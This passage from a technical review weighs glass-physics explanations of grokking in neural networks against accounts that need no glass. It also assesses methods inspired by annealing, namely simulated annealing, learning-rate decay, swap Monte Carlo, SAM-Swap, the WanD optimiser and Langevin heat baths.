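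Rounding errors probably do not explain the slowing that Chan and colleagues measured, because the gradient in their network still opposed the decay. The modified gradient is harder to interpret because it keeps the network from lowering its loss simply by making its predictions more confident, which supporters of the glass account could regard as a form of slower cooling.

### Which observations favour which account?

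| Observation | Glass account | Accounts without a glass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay roughly inversely proportional to weight decay | Gives no reason for it | Follows from shrinking weights |
| Output scale changes the delay at the same initial speed of fitting | Needs a separate explanation | Follows from fixed and learned features |
| Grokking without weight decay | Allowed | Explained by learned features or numerical effects, but not by decay |
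| High-entropy networks generalise on the two rules that grok | Central to the account | Not predicted |
| x³ + xy² + y never generalises | High-entropy networks also fail | Compatible with the lack of a cheap circuit, which nobody measured |
| Weights slow down long before and after generalisation | Resembles ageing | Expected if decay and gradient nearly balance, but not calculated |

The glass account's main advantage is the entropy map, which identified the learnable rules without using the path that training took. The other accounts offer no such measurement, but they explain the length of the delay better because their formulas include the training settings.

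The slowing of the weights could distinguish the two explanations. An experimenter could train several copies of a network without weight decay for different waiting times, then switch the decay on and record how much longer each copy takes to generalise. If the delay is the time the weights take to shrink, the waiting time should affect it only by changing the weight norm. A norm 20 per cent larger would add about 180 steps at η = 0.001 and λ = 1. If the network ages like the small ones that Herrera Segura and colleagues measured, waiting ten times longer should make the remaining delay about five times longer.

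## Have ideas from cooling and annealing improved training?

An analogy can be useful without being exact if it leads to better methods. But noise and gradual cooling are easy to try and can help a network for reasons unrelated to glass, so for each method it matters whether there was a physical reason to expect a gain or whether the analogy was only a source of ideas.

### Simulated annealing

The best-known method of this kind came from computer design. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, wanted better ways to divide up a circuit, place its components and route its wires. Each design has a cost, such as the total length of wire, and there are far too many designs to check them all. They treated the cost as an energy and searched with the Metropolis algorithm, which physicists use to simulate a material at a fixed temperature T:

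1. Make a small random change to the design.
2. Compute ΔE, the resulting change in cost.
3. Keep the change if the cost has not risen. If it has, keep the change with probability exp(−ΔE/T), and otherwise undo it.

At T = 1, the search keeps 37 per cent of the changes that raise the cost by 1. At T = 0.1, it keeps about one in 22,000. Simulated annealing starts at a high temperature, where the design changes freely, and lowers T slowly. A search that keeps only improvements corresponds to a quench to absolute zero, and it stops at the first design that no single change can improve.

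Physics supplied reasons for using this method as well as the idea. The acceptance rule guarantees that, given enough time at a fixed T, the search finds each design with a probability proportional to exp(−E/T). The advice to cool slowly also follows from how materials behave. The search may still miss the best design in a given time, because some problems are glassy and the search falls out of equilibrium at any practical cooling rate. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on circuit design and on finding short routes through up to several thousand cities.

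Network training does not normally use this rule. In a network with hundreds of thousands of weights that already has a low loss, nearly every sizeable random change makes the loss worse, and the gradient gives a downhill direction with far less computation. Training resembles simulated annealing in its schedule, with strong noise at first and less later.

### Learning-rate decay as cooling

Most long training runs lower the learning rate towards the end. In *Neural Thermodynamic Laws*, Liu and colleagues explain why this works with a model that has only two weights:

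loss = c(y) + ½k(y)x²

The loss surface is a steep valley with a river along the bottom. Training drifts slowly down the river, in the y direction, while gradient noise bounces it from side to side, in the x direction. A high learning rate speeds up the drift but also widens the bouncing, which adds to the loss.

Cutting the learning rate to zero would not remove this extra loss, because the weights would stop moving. A lower rate brings the weights to a lower temperature, but they take longer to reach it. In ordinary cooling, by contrast, a colder surface draws heat out of a hot object faster.

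The best compromise follows from the formula for gradient noise given earlier. If V is the variance of x, one step at learning rate η changes it to (1 − ηk)²V + η²s/B. Suppose training has settled at some rate. Another step at that rate leaves V unchanged, and so does a step at a rate of zero. Since the new variance is a quadratic function of the rate, its lowest value lies midway between the two, at half the old rate. Choosing the best rate at every later step in the same way gives

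1/V_new = 1/V + k²B/s

and therefore the schedule

η_t ≈ (η/2) / (1 + t/t_h), where t_h = 2/(ηk)

The learning rate should halve immediately and then fall roughly as 1/t. Reaching a final rate of η_min takes at most about 2/(kη_min) steps regardless of the initial rate, so halving the final rate doubles the number needed.

Liu and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 10,000 weights, all with curvature 2, at a learning rate of 0.1. The formula gives t_h = 10, and when they varied both t_h and the size of the first drop, the loss was lowest at the predicted values. But a real network has many curvatures. At a learning rate of 0.001, t_h is 20 steps for a curvature of 100 and 2,000 steps for a curvature of 1, so no single schedule is best for both. When they gave the simulated weights different curvatures, the flattest directions kept the most excess loss.

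In the GPT-2 runs described earlier, which lasted 10,000 steps, the validation loss was about 3.145 plus 110 times the final learning rate, except at the lowest rates. Halving the final rate from 0.0006 to 0.0003 lowered the loss by 0.033, or 1 per cent. The best final rate was about 0.00005, not zero. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a decay phase of only 1,000 steps, too short for the weights to keep up with the falling rate. This is a mild version of how a liquid falls out of equilibrium when it is cooled too fast.

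They also varied the learning rate used before the decay, from 0.0003 to 0.0012. The loss depended mainly on the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so doubling the rate had about the same effect as doubling the number of steps. They therefore recommend a high rate followed by a decay. Higher rates lowered the final loss until 16-bit arithmetic failed at 0.0015.

The physics predicted the best schedule in the simulation and the linear dependence on the final rate in GPT-2. The 1/t schedule is less well tested, because the GPT-2 runs used a cosine-shaped decay. Liu and colleagues point out that other researchers had already found that similarly shaped schedules worked better than linear or cosine ones, but the theory explains those results only after the fact. The GPT-2 runs were also short, and Liu and colleagues note that entropic forces, by which noise pushes the weights towards wider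 parts of the valley, might matter more later in training.

None of this physics is specific to glass, so the success of learning-rate decay is not evidence that networks are glassy. The model has one valley and no barriers, and its relaxation time, about 1/(ηk), only doubles when the learning rate halves.

### Swapping particles

Researchers who simulate glasses have a problem much like grokking. Their ordinary simulations can follow a liquid in equilibrium only up to relaxation times of between a microsecond and a millisecond, five to eight orders of magnitude short of the 100 seconds that define T_g. *Computational Methods toward Ultrastable Glasses* (Leoni, Ozawa and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for overcoming this limit and finds swap Monte Carlo the most efficient for mixtures of particles of many different sizes.

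Swap Monte Carlo alternates ordinary small moves with attempts to exchange the diameters of two particles. It accepts an exchange with probability min{1, exp(−ΔU/T)}, where ΔU is the change in energy. This is the Metropolis rule again, so the simulated liquid reaches the same equilibrium state as it would through ordinary motion, but much sooner.

The exchanges help because a caged particle can escape if it or one of its neighbours shrinks. *Monte Carlo simulations of glass-forming liquids beyond Metropolis*, a 2024 paper, describes the exchanges as turning the diameter from a constant into a fluctuating quantity. Each particle can then also change in a way that the cage does not block.

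Large gains came only after researchers adapted the simulated liquid to the method. *Computer simulations of the glass transition and glassy materials* (2022) puts an early estimate of the speed-up at about two orders of magnitude. After researchers optimised both the range of particle sizes and the algorithm, it could be much more than ten orders of magnitude. The method needs particles of different sizes, since exchanging two identical particles changes nothing. *Recent Advances in Metallic Glasses* (2025) notes that it does not work for every model glass. One standard mixture becomes suitable when researchers add 1 per cent of medium-sized particles. For two-atom molecules whose sizes vary by 5 to 10 per cent, *Swap Monte Carlo for diatomic molecules* (2025) estimates a speed-up of 10³ to 10⁶.

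### Swapping weights

Chan and colleagues adapted the idea to grokking in a method they call SAM-Swap. It treats each weight as a particle and exchanges the values of weights within a layer:

1. Measure the path dimension, described earlier, over the last 20 epochs. Continue only if it is below 1.1, meaning that the weights are moving along a nearly straight path.
2. Save a copy of the weights.
3. Choose random pairs of weights, one pair for every hundred weights in the layer, and exchange the values within each pair.
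4. Compute the training loss. If it is higher than it was at the very start of training, restore the saved weights.

The last step is much more permissive than the Metropolis rule. A network that guesses at random among 67 answers has a loss of about 4.2, so this step can accept a swap that erases nearly everything the network has memorised. The step also does not preserve any equilibrium distribution.

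| | Swap Monte Carlo | SAM-Swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What changes places | Diameters of two particles | Values of about 2 per cent of a layer's weights |
| When a swap stands | Metropolis rule at temperature T | Loss no higher than at the start of training |
| Equilibrium state | Unchanged | No guarantee |
| Speed-up | Ten orders of magnitude or more in the best cases | About 4.6 times |

On x² + y modulo 67, networks trained using SAM-Swap without weight decay generalised after about 650 epochs, compared with about 3,000 for AdamW with weight decay. Exchanging fewer weights brought back the usual delay, and exchanging many more made training erratic.

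Chan and colleagues also tried adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight, which sped up generalisation by a similar amount. The two disturbances may be about the same size. If the weight norm is 30, as in the fixed-norm runs described earlier, exchanging 2 per cent of the weights at random would move the network a distance of about 6 in weight space, and the noise would move it about 4.6.

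This makes it doubtful that the exchange itself matters. In a glass, swaps do something that random kicks cannot, because strong enough kicks would heat the glass and melt it. In the network, plain noise did nearly as well as swaps, and Power and colleagues had already found in their first experiments on grokking that noise helps. So the idea for the trial came from glass physics, but the gain was not a prediction of the theory. A more specific prediction would be that swaps work better than noise of equal size. The method has only been tested on modular arithmetic, with one small transformer, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether it would help with other tasks or realistic models.

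### WanD

Zhang and colleagues built their optimiser, WanD, directly on the entropy maps. If generalising networks fill most of the weight space at low training loss, an optimiser that explores at random should find them without a long delay. WanD uses the same walk as the maps, with one important difference. The maps use the answers to the test examples, which an optimiser must not see, so WanD estimates the entropy S only as a function of the training loss L. At each step, it reads the slope of the current estimate and gives each weight c the acceleration

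−(dS/d ln L)(∂ln L/∂c)

It then applies friction and random kicks, moves the weights, and adds a small bump to the estimate at the current ln L, as in the maps.

Zhang and colleagues again add an artificial entropy at high loss, which grows with the square of how far ln L is above a chosen value. Its slope pushes the network steadily towards low loss, where the bumps push it away from losses it has already visited.

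The acceleration formula also changes training in a way unrelated to entropy. The gradient of ln L is the ordinary gradient divided by L, so at a loss of 0.001 it is a thousand times larger. In a memorising network, the ordinary gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to the loss, and dividing by L cancels that shrinkage. WanD therefore removes the weak gradients that Zhang and colleagues blame for the delay, whether or not generalising networks have higher entropy. Two further runs, one without the kicks and one without the bumps, would help show which part matters.

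On addition modulo 67, WanD and AdamW both generalised after about 2,000 steps. WanD took about 50 seconds per thousand steps and AdamW about 72, for totals of roughly 100 and 144 seconds. With WanD, the gap between training and test accuracy that characterises grokking largely disappeared. Since test accuracy rose at about the same step as with AdamW, WanD must have closed the gap by delaying memorisation of the training examples.

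One would expect slower cooling to slow memorisation, so this fits the glass account. The account also suggests that avoiding the glass should save the time otherwise spent relaxing, but on addition doing so saved no steps.

The results were better on x² + y, where the delay is longer. With half of the table for training, WanD generalised nearly three times as fast as AdamW. For this comparison, Zhang and colleagues combined the two optimisers to stop WanD becoming unstable late in training. At each step, WanD's update had weight α and AdamW's had weight 1 − α, with

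α = (2A − 1)²

where A is the accuracy on the test examples. The formula makes α fall from 1 to 0 as A rises to 50 per cent, and then rise back to 1. Zhang and colleagues describe the opposite, with WanD's share increasing first and decreasing later, so either the formula or the description contains a mistake.

Both versions use test accuracy to determine when the optimiser changes its behaviour. AdamW did not use test accuracy, so the comparison is unfair. Using a third set of examples to set α would solve this. A smaller concern is that both optimisers used a learning rate of 0.003, although Zhang and colleagues had trained AdamW on this rule at 0.005 in their main experiments, and the same value is not equivalent in the two methods.

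WanD did show clearly, in its grokking result, that the network generalised even though its weight norm rose throughout training, to about 175. This and the other cases of grokking with growing weights count against the idea that a network can generalise only after its weights shrink to a particular norm.

Of the methods applied to grokking, WanD is the most closely connected to the glass account. The entropy maps gave reason to expect it to find generalising networks, though they did not predict how quickly. They also imply that WanD should fail on x³ + xy² + y, because the highest-entropy networks for that rule do not generalise. This would be a useful test, because an optimiser that helped only by strengthening weak gradients would not necessarily fail there.

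Zhang and colleagues call WanD a toy optimiser. They have tested it only on arithmetic tasks, and its results depend heavily on the learning rate, temperature and friction. They suggest adding parallel tempering, in which copies of a system run at different temperatures and sometimes swap temperatures, so that a copy stuck at a low temperature can escape at a higher one. According to Leoni and colleagues, the first tests of parallel tempering on model glasses gained only one or two orders of magnitude.

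### Adding a real heat bath

Dong found that none of SGD's ordinary settings qualifies as a temperature, and added Langevin noise as a proper heat bath to control when a circuit forms. The circuits Dong studied have several parts and are useless unless all of them are in place. Dong treated their formation like the nucleation of a crystal.

Crystals nucleate fastest at an intermediate temperature, and Dong reasoned that circuits should likewise form fastest at an intermediate noise level. Some noise helps a circuit's parts come together by chance, but too much destroys the circuit as it forms. If there is no barrier to forming the circuit, noise should only slow training.

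The experiments with small transformers agreed with this. For two-part circuits, any added noise slowed learning or made no difference. For three-part circuits, learning was fastest at T ≈ 0.003, and the best temperature shortened the learning time by 23 to 41 per cent. Dong's formula, with its constants fixed in advance, predicted the learning times in new conditions with a median error of 14 per cent. Annealing at the best temperature was also about twice as fast as Grokfast, a method that speeds up grokking by amplifying the slowly changing part of the gradient.

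These are the most specific predictions of any method here, but they come from the theory of crystals, not glasses. They may also be less secure than they seem, because in one of Dong's tasks, networks that were supposed to need three or more parts had found a shortcut with two. If the annealing runs used that task, the difference between two-part and three-part circuits has some other cause.

Noise at a high enough temperature destroys, or "melts", circuits that have already formed. Dong tested this on Pythia, a family of public language models, using a circuit that continues repeated text. If "Mr Dursley" appeared earlier, the circuit makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mr". One of its parts is an attention head that looks back to the previous word. Noise at T = 0.001 destroyed the circuit but left this head working, and the head survived five to six times as much noise as the circuit.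 Dong suggests using this difference to remove one ability from a model while keeping others. Physics isn't needed to explain the order of melting, though, since anything that needs all its parts fails when the first one does.

Dong also used the bath to hold circuits in a half-formed state, and here the result resembled a quenched glass. In 16 attempts on real text, the circuit never finished forming after the noise was switched off. The noise had made the weights 5 to 24 times larger, and the network stayed in that disordered state. Rescaling the attention weights to a normal size before continuing, a step with no counterpart in the heat treatment of glass, let the circuit finish forming in all six attempts.

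Dong ran the melting tests on two families of public language models, Pythia and OLMo. The largest model in the study had about 1.4 billion weights. The annealing results come from small transformers on artificial tasks. Dong presents the schedules as proof that this kind of control is possible and does not recommend running ordinary training with a heat bath.
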